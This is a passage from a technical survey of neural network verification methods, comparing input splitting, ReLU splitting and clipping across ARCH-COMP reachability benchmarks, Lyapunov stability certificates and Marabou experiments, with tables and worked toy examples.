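| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | CROWN-Reach | none reported | 0.6 s |
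| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | NNV | 1,400 | 99 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 0.1 in each | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 0.1 in each | JuliaReach | 240 | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.05 in two, 0.01 in two | JuliaReach | 21 | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.3 in each | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 s |
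| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.3 in each | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 0.2 in two, others fixed | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 0.2 in two, others fixed | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 0.2 in two, others fixed | immrax | 225 | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.8 in six, others fixed | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

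(TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight.)

The number of pieces depends heavily on the tool. For the single pendulum, it ranges from apparently one to 1,400 for the same network, plant and initial box. More pieces don't necessarily take longer. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach and finished 12 times as fast. JuliaReach's time for that problem fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 in 2026 with the same 72 pieces, after its developers rewrote the underlying libraries.

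In TORA, the amount of input splitting also varied with the type of activation. JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for the ReLU controller but no splitting for the sigmoid and tanh controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the opposite pattern for NNV, which split the initial box into 384 pieces for the sigmoid controller and 768 for the tanh controller, and reports no splitting for the ReLU controller. NNV's star sets can represent ReLUs exactly, which may be why it needed input splits only for the smooth activations. The smooth controllers also have a different property to verify and smaller initial boxes, so these results don't isolate the effect of the activation.

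The double pendulum provides the strongest evidence for splitting in the 2026 results. The two tools that split its initial box proved the property, while CORA, which uses more flexible sets called polynomial zonotopes, could not decide it. On the standard navigation controller, both tools that succeeded had to split, including CORA, which took 412 seconds. On the quadrotor, however, CORA proved the property in 33 seconds with no splitting reported, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

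Cases like these can show that splitting works on a particular system and give a realistic idea of how many pieces it takes. They don't show that splitting was the best choice, because no tool also ran with neuron splits and few developers report whether a coarser split failed. The developers choose the pieces by hand for each benchmark, and the times exclude the hours spent finding a suitable split. The participants also select the benchmarks, which Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge may favour some tools. They state that the competition isn't meant to rank the tools.

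The same benchmark can differ between tools. In the standard version, the controller updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it in between. The immrax tool models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the single pendulum violates its property, whereas the other tools prove that the property holds.

### CLIPPER and the discrete-time benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues converted the ARCH-COMP systems to discrete time before testing CLIPPER. They assume that the plant's rates of change stay constant during each time step, instead of solving its equations between updates. This assumption can change whether a system reaches its goal. Several ARCH-COMP tools prove that TORA does so with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but it does not in the discrete versions. CLIPPER's times therefore cannot be compared with those in the previous table, although Akinwande and colleagues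 ran the competing tools on the same discrete systems.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | unsolved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Airplane (property fails) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | unsolved |
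| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsolved | unsolved |

CLIPPER first computes a box for every time step. If these boxes are too loose, it bounds the later states as functions of the initial ones. If that also fails, it splits. Each piece then gets its own boxes for every later step, so one split tightens them all.

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved eight. In four of the problems CLIPPER solved, the property fails, and solving meant computing the reachable sets. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, since the set of states turns with the vehicle's heading but CLIPPER stores it as an axis-aligned box. CLIPPER makes up for the lost precision with more splits, which take time.

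Spacecraft docking has only four state variables, yet no tool has solved it in either version of the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues blame the property, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear formula:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance from the target.

The property may also be hard to prove because the safety margin is small. At the corner of the initial box where both position coordinates are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the margin is at most 0.007 before the spacecraft moves. Halving the range of initial velocities raises the initial margin at the closest corner to 0.205, and JuliaReach can then prove the property, so a small margin can evidently be as serious an obstacle as a large number of variables.

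### Checking a Lyapunov function box by box

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps. To prove that a system settles at a target state, its equilibrium, and stays there, engineers use a Lyapunov function V. This function is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Researchers often train a second neural network as V and must then prove that it has these properties throughout a region.

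This is an ordinary verification problem, with the drop V(x) − V(next x) as the margin. Each check covers only one step, so errors don't build up over time as they do in reachability analysis. But the region is usually much larger, because it should include every state from which the controller should recover.

V must also fall throughout a region that the system cannot leave. Even if V falls at every state in a box B, a trajectory could still cross the edge of B and reach unchecked states. The usual remedy is to choose a level ρ so that the states in B with V below ρ form an area that does not touch the edge of B. A trajectory that starts in this area stays in it because V keeps falling.

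*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses α,β-CROWN for this check. A box passes if V decreases throughout it, or if V is at least ρ throughout it, which places the box outside the region being certified. If the bounds prove neither condition, the verifier splits the box along its dimensions and tries again. The largest provable ρ is found by bisection, which repeats this search for each candidate ρ, so a single certificate can require many complete verification runs.

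The "output feedback" in the title refers to controllers that receive only some measurements and must estimate the rest of the state. The verifier then has to cover the estimation errors as well as the states, so a problem with two variables, such as a pendulum, can become one with four.

### The boxes around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium itself, the system stays put and the drop is exactly zero. Suppose the next state is x/3 and V = x². Over an interval [a, b] of positive states, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the drop of a² − b²/9:

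| Interval | Lower bound on the drop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.111 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.139 | passes |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.028 | split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.035 | passes |
| [0, 0.25] | −0.007 | split |

Each halving resolves the outer half but leaves a smaller unresolved interval at zero, so the splitting never terminates. This is the cluster problem from global optimization, with a margin of exactly zero.

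The verifier can at least approach the equilibrium quickly if its errors shrink along with the drop, as they do here. Seven halvings bring it to within 0.01 of zero, and ten to within 0.001. A Lipschitz bound with one constant for the whole region needs many more intervals. The drop is 8x²/9, so its slope on [0, 1] is at most 16/9, and an interval centred at c passes only if it is narrower than c². Getting to within 0.01 of zero then takes about 100 intervals or more, and to within 0.001 about 1,000.

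Each round of halving produces more boxes as the number of variables grows. In d dimensions, 2ᵈ boxes meet at the equilibrium, and halving every side of each one produces 4ᵈ smaller boxes. That makes 16 boxes per round for two variables, 4,096 for six and about 17 million for 12, even if every box that doesn't touch the equilibrium is verified without further splitting.

The simplest solution is to exclude a small neighbourhood, such as all states within 0.01 of the equilibrium, and prove that the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere else. This shows that every trajectory from the area reaches the neighbourhood. It doesn't show that the trajectory converges to the equilibrium or even stays close, since one step from inside the neighbourhood could land outside it. The verifier can rule out large jumps by bounding that step. Such a proof may be enough for a drone that only has to hover within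 a centimetre of its target.

A separate local proof can cover the whole neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Suppose the next state is x/3 + x². Its size is at most |x|·(1/3 + |x|), which is less than |x| when 0 < |x| < 2/3. This proves the drop for infinitely many small intervals that halving would otherwise have to check. With several variables, the same argument uses a quadratic V and the linear approximation of the loop at the equilibrium, and a standard matrix calculation replaces the algebra. It also needs a bound on how far the real system departs from the linear one. If a ReLU controller has a kink at the equilibrium, each linear piece that meets there needs its own argument.

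Placing a cut at the equilibrium can also help. Let V = |x| instead of x², again with x/3 as the next state. On an interval such as [−0.1, 0.1], linear relaxation has to enclose the kink at zero and can give a negative bound. On [0, 0.1], the drop in V is 2x/3, and its lower bound is 0. This is enough if the verifier checks a slightly stronger condition, such as V falling by at least 1% of its value, because that condition holds with equality at zero and forces V to fall everywhere else. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* changes α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, because the bounds have to be tightest there.

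### Results on Lyapunov functions

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* credits the fast bounds that α,β-CROWN computes on graphics processors with making its harder verification problems solvable. α,β-CROWN also got a perfect score on LSNC-ReLU, the set of Lyapunov questions in the 2025 competition. This shows that the method can handle six variables, but no other tool has an entry to compare it with.

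Later work has improved both the search, as clipping did on the cart-pole problem, and the networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* cites work that uses branch and bound when training Lyapunov-stable controllers, to try to make them easier to certify.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, give a better idea of how often splitting is necessary. They collected all 680 verification questions that arose while another group's method trained a Lyapunov certificate for a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. The verifier Marabou tried each question for five seconds and halved the widest side of the box if it ran out of time. It settled 189 questions without a cut. Of the other 491, it solved 489 within 20 minutes each, and the average time was 84 seconds. (Reusing information from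 earlier boxes nearly halved that.)

These questions are less selective than a list of finished certificates because they include failed attempts. However, they all come from one system. Marabou also splits on ReLUs within each box, so the times don't measure input splitting alone.

### Where the dimensions run out

The largest Lyapunov function case in these studies is the eight-variable robot arm of Wei and colleagues, which took 9.5 hours, almost 70 times as long as their six-variable drone. If each additional pair of variables multiplied the time by the same factor, 10 variables would take four weeks and 12 would take more than five years. This is only a rough guide, because the systems differ in more than their number of variables.

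Reachability analysis has been applied to systems with 12 state variables, but that number overstates how many dimensions had to be split. In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 variables start at exactly zero, and CROWN-Reach split only four of the others, into 8, 8, 8 and 2 parts. Splitting all six of the others into eight parts each would have made 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate. CLIPPER's airplane result also involves 12 variables, but six are fixed at the start, and the property is false. ReachLipBnB's largest system, another quadrotor model, had six variables.

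Splitting can fail abruptly, as JuliaReach's quadrotor result shows. JuliaReach proved the property only for an initial box 100 times narrower than required in each of the six variables, and covering the full box would take 10¹² pieces of that size. But splitting looks feasible for the four-variable cart-pole benchmark, where CORA proved the property in 227 seconds for a box with 40% of the required width in each variable. Dividing each variable's range into three would give 81 pieces and take about five hours, provided that the outer pieces, which start further from the upright position, are no harder to verify than the central one.

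When more than about six dimensions vary, tools rely more on sets that follow the shape of the true reachable set. The clearest success is CORA's quadrotor proof, which took 33 seconds, but CORA failed on the discrete version of the same quadrotor and on the discrete airplane. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the computation its sets require grows too fast with the number of state variables and network size.

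Physical reasoning can settle some input boxes without analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues use it on an emergency braking system with a camera-based controller. An earlier method had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 boxes and left 3,868 undecided. Drag slows the car even if the controller never brakes, so if drag alone would stop the car in time, the box is safe whatever the network does. Checking this takes microseconds.

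Training can also reduce the number of pieces. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. CORA took 412 seconds with splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds without splitting for the other.

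## Verifiers that combine input and activation splitting

A verifier can use both kinds of split in one search. Marabou, a solver developed from Reluplex, can split the input box first and then split on ReLUs inside each piece. CLIPPER chooses between the two at every step. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, uses information from either kind of split to shrink the input box without creating another subproblem.

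### One cut, then one ReLU split

A toy network from *Learning to Split* is small enough to compare the options by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. It has two hidden neurons,

p = ReLU(2x₁) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its output is q − p, which never exceeds 0. Suppose the task is to prove that the output stays below 0.25.

Both neurons are unstable on the whole box, since p's input ranges over [−2, 2] and q's over [−2, 1]. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 2/3 at best. Now cut x₁ at 0:

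- In the left half, 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂ are never positive. Both neurons are off and the output is 0, which proves this half.
- In the right half, 2x₁ is never negative, so p is on. The input of q ranges over [−1, 1], so q is still unstable, and the upper bound is 1/2.

Each half has two neurons, and the cut fixes three of these four neuron states. Splitting on q in the right half fixes the last one. The output there is −x₁ − x₂ if q is on and −2x₁ if q is off. Neither exceeds 0, so the proof is complete after five bound computations.

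Input cuts alone need seven, because the verifier has to cut x₁ twice more near zero. Splitting on q at the start needs only three. If q is off, the output is −p, which is at most 0. If q is on, the output is x₁ − x₂ − p, which is at most −x₂ because p is at least x₁. Mixing the splits therefore beats input splitting here, but not activation splitting with the right neuron.

### Cutting the box first

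Marabou's combined mode is called split-and-conquer. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe it as a queue of subproblems with time limits:

1. Cut the input box into as many parts as there are processors, and give each part a short time limit.
2. Run the ReLU-splitting solver on each part.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, stop. If it proves the part, discard it.
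4. If time runs out, cut the part again and put the pieces in the queue with a longer limit.

In their tests, step 4 split a box into four pieces and raised the time limit by half. Easy boxes need no further splitting, while hard ones are divided into smaller pieces that get more time.

If the solver times out on a part, its work on that part is wasted. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than a quarter of the solver calls can time out when the property holds and each split makes four parts. Each timeout leads to four more calls, so t timeouts imply at least 4t + 1 calls in total. This bounds the share of calls that are wasted but not the share of time, since a call that times out runs for the full time limit and others may finish almost at once.

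Balanced cuts also make parallel solving faster. Suppose one cut gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. The total work is the same, but with two processors the first cut takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

Split-and-conquer can also divide the problem by ReLU states instead of inputs. The solver splits on ReLUs inside each part either way, so comparing the two modes shows what adding input cuts gains. Wu and colleagues ran both on eight cores, with an hour per question, and ran the plain solver on one core. The table gives the number of properties proved:

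| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | Plain solver | Input cuts first | ReLU splits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 141 | 110 | 147 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 140 | 78 | 181 |

(TinyTaxiNet is a set of networks that estimate an aircraft's position from a camera image.)

On ACAS Xu, combining input and ReLU splits produced five more proofs than ReLU splits alone, and both modes found 45 counterexamples. On the image networks, splitting the input did worse than no partitioning, even with eight times as many cores. Splitting one pixel's range barely simplifies the problem, so the solver has to work through many subproblems, each about as hard as the original.

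The same tests included Neurify, which Wu and colleagues say partitions the input region on ACAS Xu. The VeriNet thesis describes that version the same way. Neurify proved 133 of the properties in 1,438 seconds in total, while Marabou with input cuts took 48,954 seconds to prove 130. Neurify found six fewer counterexamples than Marabou. The tools also compute bounds differently, so the time gap doesn't measure the effect of the splits, but it shows that adding ReLU splits to input cuts doesn't guarantee speed.

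Later versions of Marabou keep both input and activation splitting. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the solver splits the input region by default only when the network has ten or fewer inputs. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) applies the method beyond ReLUs, to networks whose neurons output only a sign, and also describes input splitting as effective when there are few inputs.

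Wu and colleagues also ran split-and-conquer with input cuts on five hard ACAS Xu questions, using up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell steadily until there were more than a hundred workers.

Venus, which Elena Botoeva and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines input cuts with a mixed-integer solver that branches on ReLU states. It also looks for dependencies between neurons. In the toy network, for example, p is off only if x₁ is at most 0, which forces q off too, so the solver can skip the case where p is off and q is on. Zhou and colleagues list 17 proofs for the later version, Venus2, on the image benchmark oval22. Input cuts are unlikely to help on images, so this result is little evidence of how well the combination works.

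### Why the two splits are hard to score together

Choosing the better split at every step requires a common score, but the usual scores for inputs and ReLUs measure different things. In the toy network, the smear value of x₁ is 4, because the slope can be as large as 2 and the interval is 2 wide. BaBSR's score for ReLUs starts from the largest relaxation error, which is 1 for p and 2/3 for q. A verifier that compared these numbers directly would split x₁, although splitting on q proves the property at once.

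The upper bound in the worse part after a split is a fairer measure. But the result depends on whether the verifier recomputes the neurons' ranges first:

| First split | Worse bound with the old ranges | Worse bound with new ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cut x₁ at 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Cut x₂ at 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Split on p | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Split on q | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier keeps the old ranges, both input cuts leave the worse bound at 2/3. They help only once it recomputes the ranges of all the neurons. Splitting on q replaces one relaxation with an exact function, so a quick estimate captures most of the gain. Quick scoring therefore favours ReLU splits over input splits, but recomputing every range for every candidate takes much longer.

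The ranking also depends on the property. *Learning to Split* considers whether the same network's output can fall to −0.5. For this property, splitting on p works better because the output is 0 whenever p is off, so the verifier can discard that case immediately.

CLIPPER, the control-system verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, combines input and neuron splits in one search. Each subproblem stores a box of inputs, limits on the system's later states, and limits on the inputs of individual neurons. Any split adds a limit to this record, and CLIPPER computes bounds the same way for every kind of split. But it never split on a neuron in the ARCH-COMP problems, so those results don't show any gain from combining the two.

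A learned rule could avoid comparing unlike scores for input and activation splits by judging each split on the search that follows it. *Learning to Split* trains a rule that chooses only among ReLUs. It penalizes each choice by the number of splits that followed, divided by the maximum possible, which is 2ᵏ − 1 for k undecided neurons. The splits that follow an input split could be counted too, but there would be no maximum to divide by, because a verifier can keep halving a box indefinitely. After about two hours of training on 5% of the questions, the published rule reduced average verification time on ACAS Xu by 5.9% to 56.2% compared with Marabou's built-in rules.

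### Using a neuron's state to shrink the box

Clip-and-Verify can trim the input box after either kind of split, so it doesn't need a common score. The linear constraint it uses for trimming comes from the output bound after an input split and from the chosen neuron's bounds after an activation split.

Write the constraint as

a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b ≤ 0.

To shrink the interval of input i, set every other input to whichever end of its interval makes the left side smallest. If cⱼ is the midpoint of input j's interval and rⱼ its half-width, the other terms then add up to

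mᵢ = the sum over all j ≠ i of (aⱼcⱼ − |aⱼ|rⱼ).

Any input that satisfies the constraint must therefore have

- xᵢ ≤ (−b − mᵢ)/aᵢ if aᵢ is positive
- xᵢ ≥ (−b − mᵢ)/aᵢ if aᵢ is negative.

If this limit is tighter than the current end of the interval, the verifier uses it as the new end. If the constraint fails everywhere in the box, the verifier can discard the subproblem. For a single constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains every input satisfying it.

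Suppose the verifier splits the toy problem on q and takes the case where q is on. Then x₁ ≥ x₂, which can be written as −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. When the verifier applies the formula to x₁, the remaining term is x₂, whose smallest value is 0, so the formula gives x₁ ≥ 0. This bound removes half the box and makes p stable. The verifier gets the benefit of splitting on x₁ without checking the other half.

Constraints from the output bound help input splitting in the same way. In the right half of the box, the relaxed upper bound is 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The output can reach 0.25 only if

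1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25 ≤ 0.

Since neither input is negative here, x₁ is at most 1/6 and x₂ is at most 1/2. This leaves one twelfth of the half. Recomputing the relaxation there gives a bound of 0.125, which completes the proof. Input splitting now needs four bound computations instead of seven.

Zhou and colleagues first split the box along one input, then apply the parent's constraint to each half. Each half has a narrower range for that input, so the formula can often remove more than it would from the undivided box. When there are several constraints, the method can apply them in parallel or in sequence. Applying them in sequence can shrink the box further, because each constraint starts from the box left by the previous one.

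After shrinking the box, the verifier reuses its stored linear equations for the neurons and finds their minimum and maximum values over the smaller box. In an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the equations.

This simple version, called relaxed clipping, becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, because the other inputs can usually offset a change in one. If d inputs have equal influence on the constraint, relaxed clipping shrinks their intervals only when zero lies in the lowest 1/d of the constraint's range. That is the lowest fifth for five inputs and the lowest 1/784 for an MNIST image.

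### Tightening neurons without keeping a box

Complete clipping, the more thorough version, applies the constraint directly to a neuron's range. Suppose the toy network had a third neuron with input 2x₂ − x₁, and the verifier had fixed q as on. The largest value of this input is 3 over the original box and 2 over the smaller one. But reaching 2 requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which violates the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂.

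To rule out such points, the verifier adds β(x₁ − x₂) for some β of at least 0. This never lowers the value at an input that satisfies the constraint, so the largest value of

(β − 1)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂

over the box is still a valid upper bound. At β = 1, the expression is just x₂, and the bound is 1. This is the exact maximum under the constraint, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The best β is always 0 or a value that makes one of the coefficients zero, here 1 or 2, so the verifier only has to sort these values and find where the bound stops improving. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This takes more computation than shrinking the box once, so when many neurons are unstable, Zhou and colleagues apply it only to some of them, chosen by a score taken from BaBSR.

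### What clipping saves and what it takes

The table breaks down Zhou and colleagues' results with input splitting on ACAS Xu, on the neural-control set lsnc, and on nn4sys, whose networks are used inside computer systems. The last column is the running time divided by the number of subproblems.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time | Time per million subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 s |
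| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 s |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 15.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 s |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 s |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 s |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 s |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 s |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 s |

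On nn4sys, complete clipping removed another 7% of the subproblems compared with relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long. The times may include start-up, which would make the last column somewhat overstate the work per subproblem when there are few subproblems. The unclipped times may also come from the 2024 competition's hardware, so the comparison between the two kinds of clipping is more reliable than either one's savings over no clipping.

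Complete clipping was much more useful on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues report in their slides that α,β-CROWN could not prove the stability of a two-dimensional quadrotor model in three days without clipping. The proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. Only complete clipping could prove stability over a larger region, which took 29 hours. On the smaller region, the two versions took about the same time per subproblem, so complete clipping was faster because it reduced the number of subproblems from 2.6 billion to 1.1 billion.

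With ReLU splitting, Zhou and colleagues used complete clipping on image networks. These are the results when they added it to β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that includes ReLU splits in its linear bounds:

| Benchmark | Proved without clipping | Proved with clipping | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 29.4 s | 28.2 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 9.2 s | 6.1 s |
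| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 8.2 s | 6.6 s |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 8.7 s | 9.5 s |

The averages cover only the properties proved, so the longer time on tinyimagenet may come from the additional proofs, which are probably harder. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping proved no additional properties but reduced the average time from 5.3 seconds to 1.4. Clipping was also tested on a vision transformer, an image network that also uses functions other than ReLU. There it raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61%, halved the average time and reduced the number of subproblems by almost 45%.

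These tests used only input splitting or only ReLU splitting on each benchmark, so the gains come from making better use of each split's constraints. The tests don't show whether alternating between the two would do better than using the more suitable one alone.

### Reusing conflicts on smaller boxes

When split-and-conquer runs out of time on a box, it normally discards everything the solver has derived there. Elsaleh and colleagues keep the conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that cannot occur together in a counterexample. If "neuron A on and neuron B off" is a conflict, the solver can skip that combination whenever it comes up again.

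The argument for reusing conflicts depends on one verification question refining another. A question refines another if both concern the same network and its input region and set of forbidden outputs are each contained in the other's. Any conflict for the original question is then also a conflict for the refined one, because an input that contradicted the conflict in the refined question would also contradict it in the original.

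Their proposition for input splitting follows directly. Each part of a split input box is a refinement of the original question, because the network and the forbidden outputs stay the same and only the input region shrinks. The verifier can therefore pass conflicts from a box to all the smaller boxes inside it.

In the toy problem with the limit of 0.25, "q off" is a conflict on the whole box because the output is then −p, so the verifier can assume q is on in every smaller box.

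Conflicts do not carry over in the other direction. Suppose the verifier is checking whether the output can fall to −0.5. In the left half of the box the output is always 0, so every combination of states is a conflict, including "p on and q off". But that combination also occurs at (0.3, 0.7) in the right half, where the output is −0.6. If the verifier applied the conflict there, it would miss a real counterexample.

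Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts in a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Marabou queries the solver after computing bounds for each subproblem. If the neuron states chosen so far include every state in a conflict, Marabou discards the subproblem. If they include all but one, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite state to the one in the conflict. For example, the conflict above means that B must be on whenever A is on.

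They tested this on the 491 Lyapunov questions for spacecraft docking that needed input cuts.

| Method | Average time | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts discarded | 84.1 s | 489 |
| Conflicts kept | 43.9 s | 491 |

This is a speedup of 1.92 times. The two questions that timed out without reuse account for at most about 2,400 of the 19,700 seconds saved. Per question, Marabou recorded an average of only 7.9 conflicts, and the inherited ones led to an average of 1.7 discarded subproblems or settled neuron states. A few of these early decisions presumably removed large parts of the search. Both versions mixed input cuts with ReLU splits, so the experiment measures the benefit of keeping conflicts, not the benefit of mixing.

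Conflict reuse also works when a verifier searches for the largest change to an image that leaves its label the same. The box for a smaller change lies inside the box for a larger one, so conflicts from the larger box remain valid in the smaller one. On an MNIST network, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 seconds to 233.5 and raised the number of solved cases from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

Reuse helps less when the solver finds few reusable conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues also used Marabou to find small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. On those images, the final sets were 0.5% smaller on average, and for about the first 20 seconds the time spent recording conflicts cancelled out any gain.
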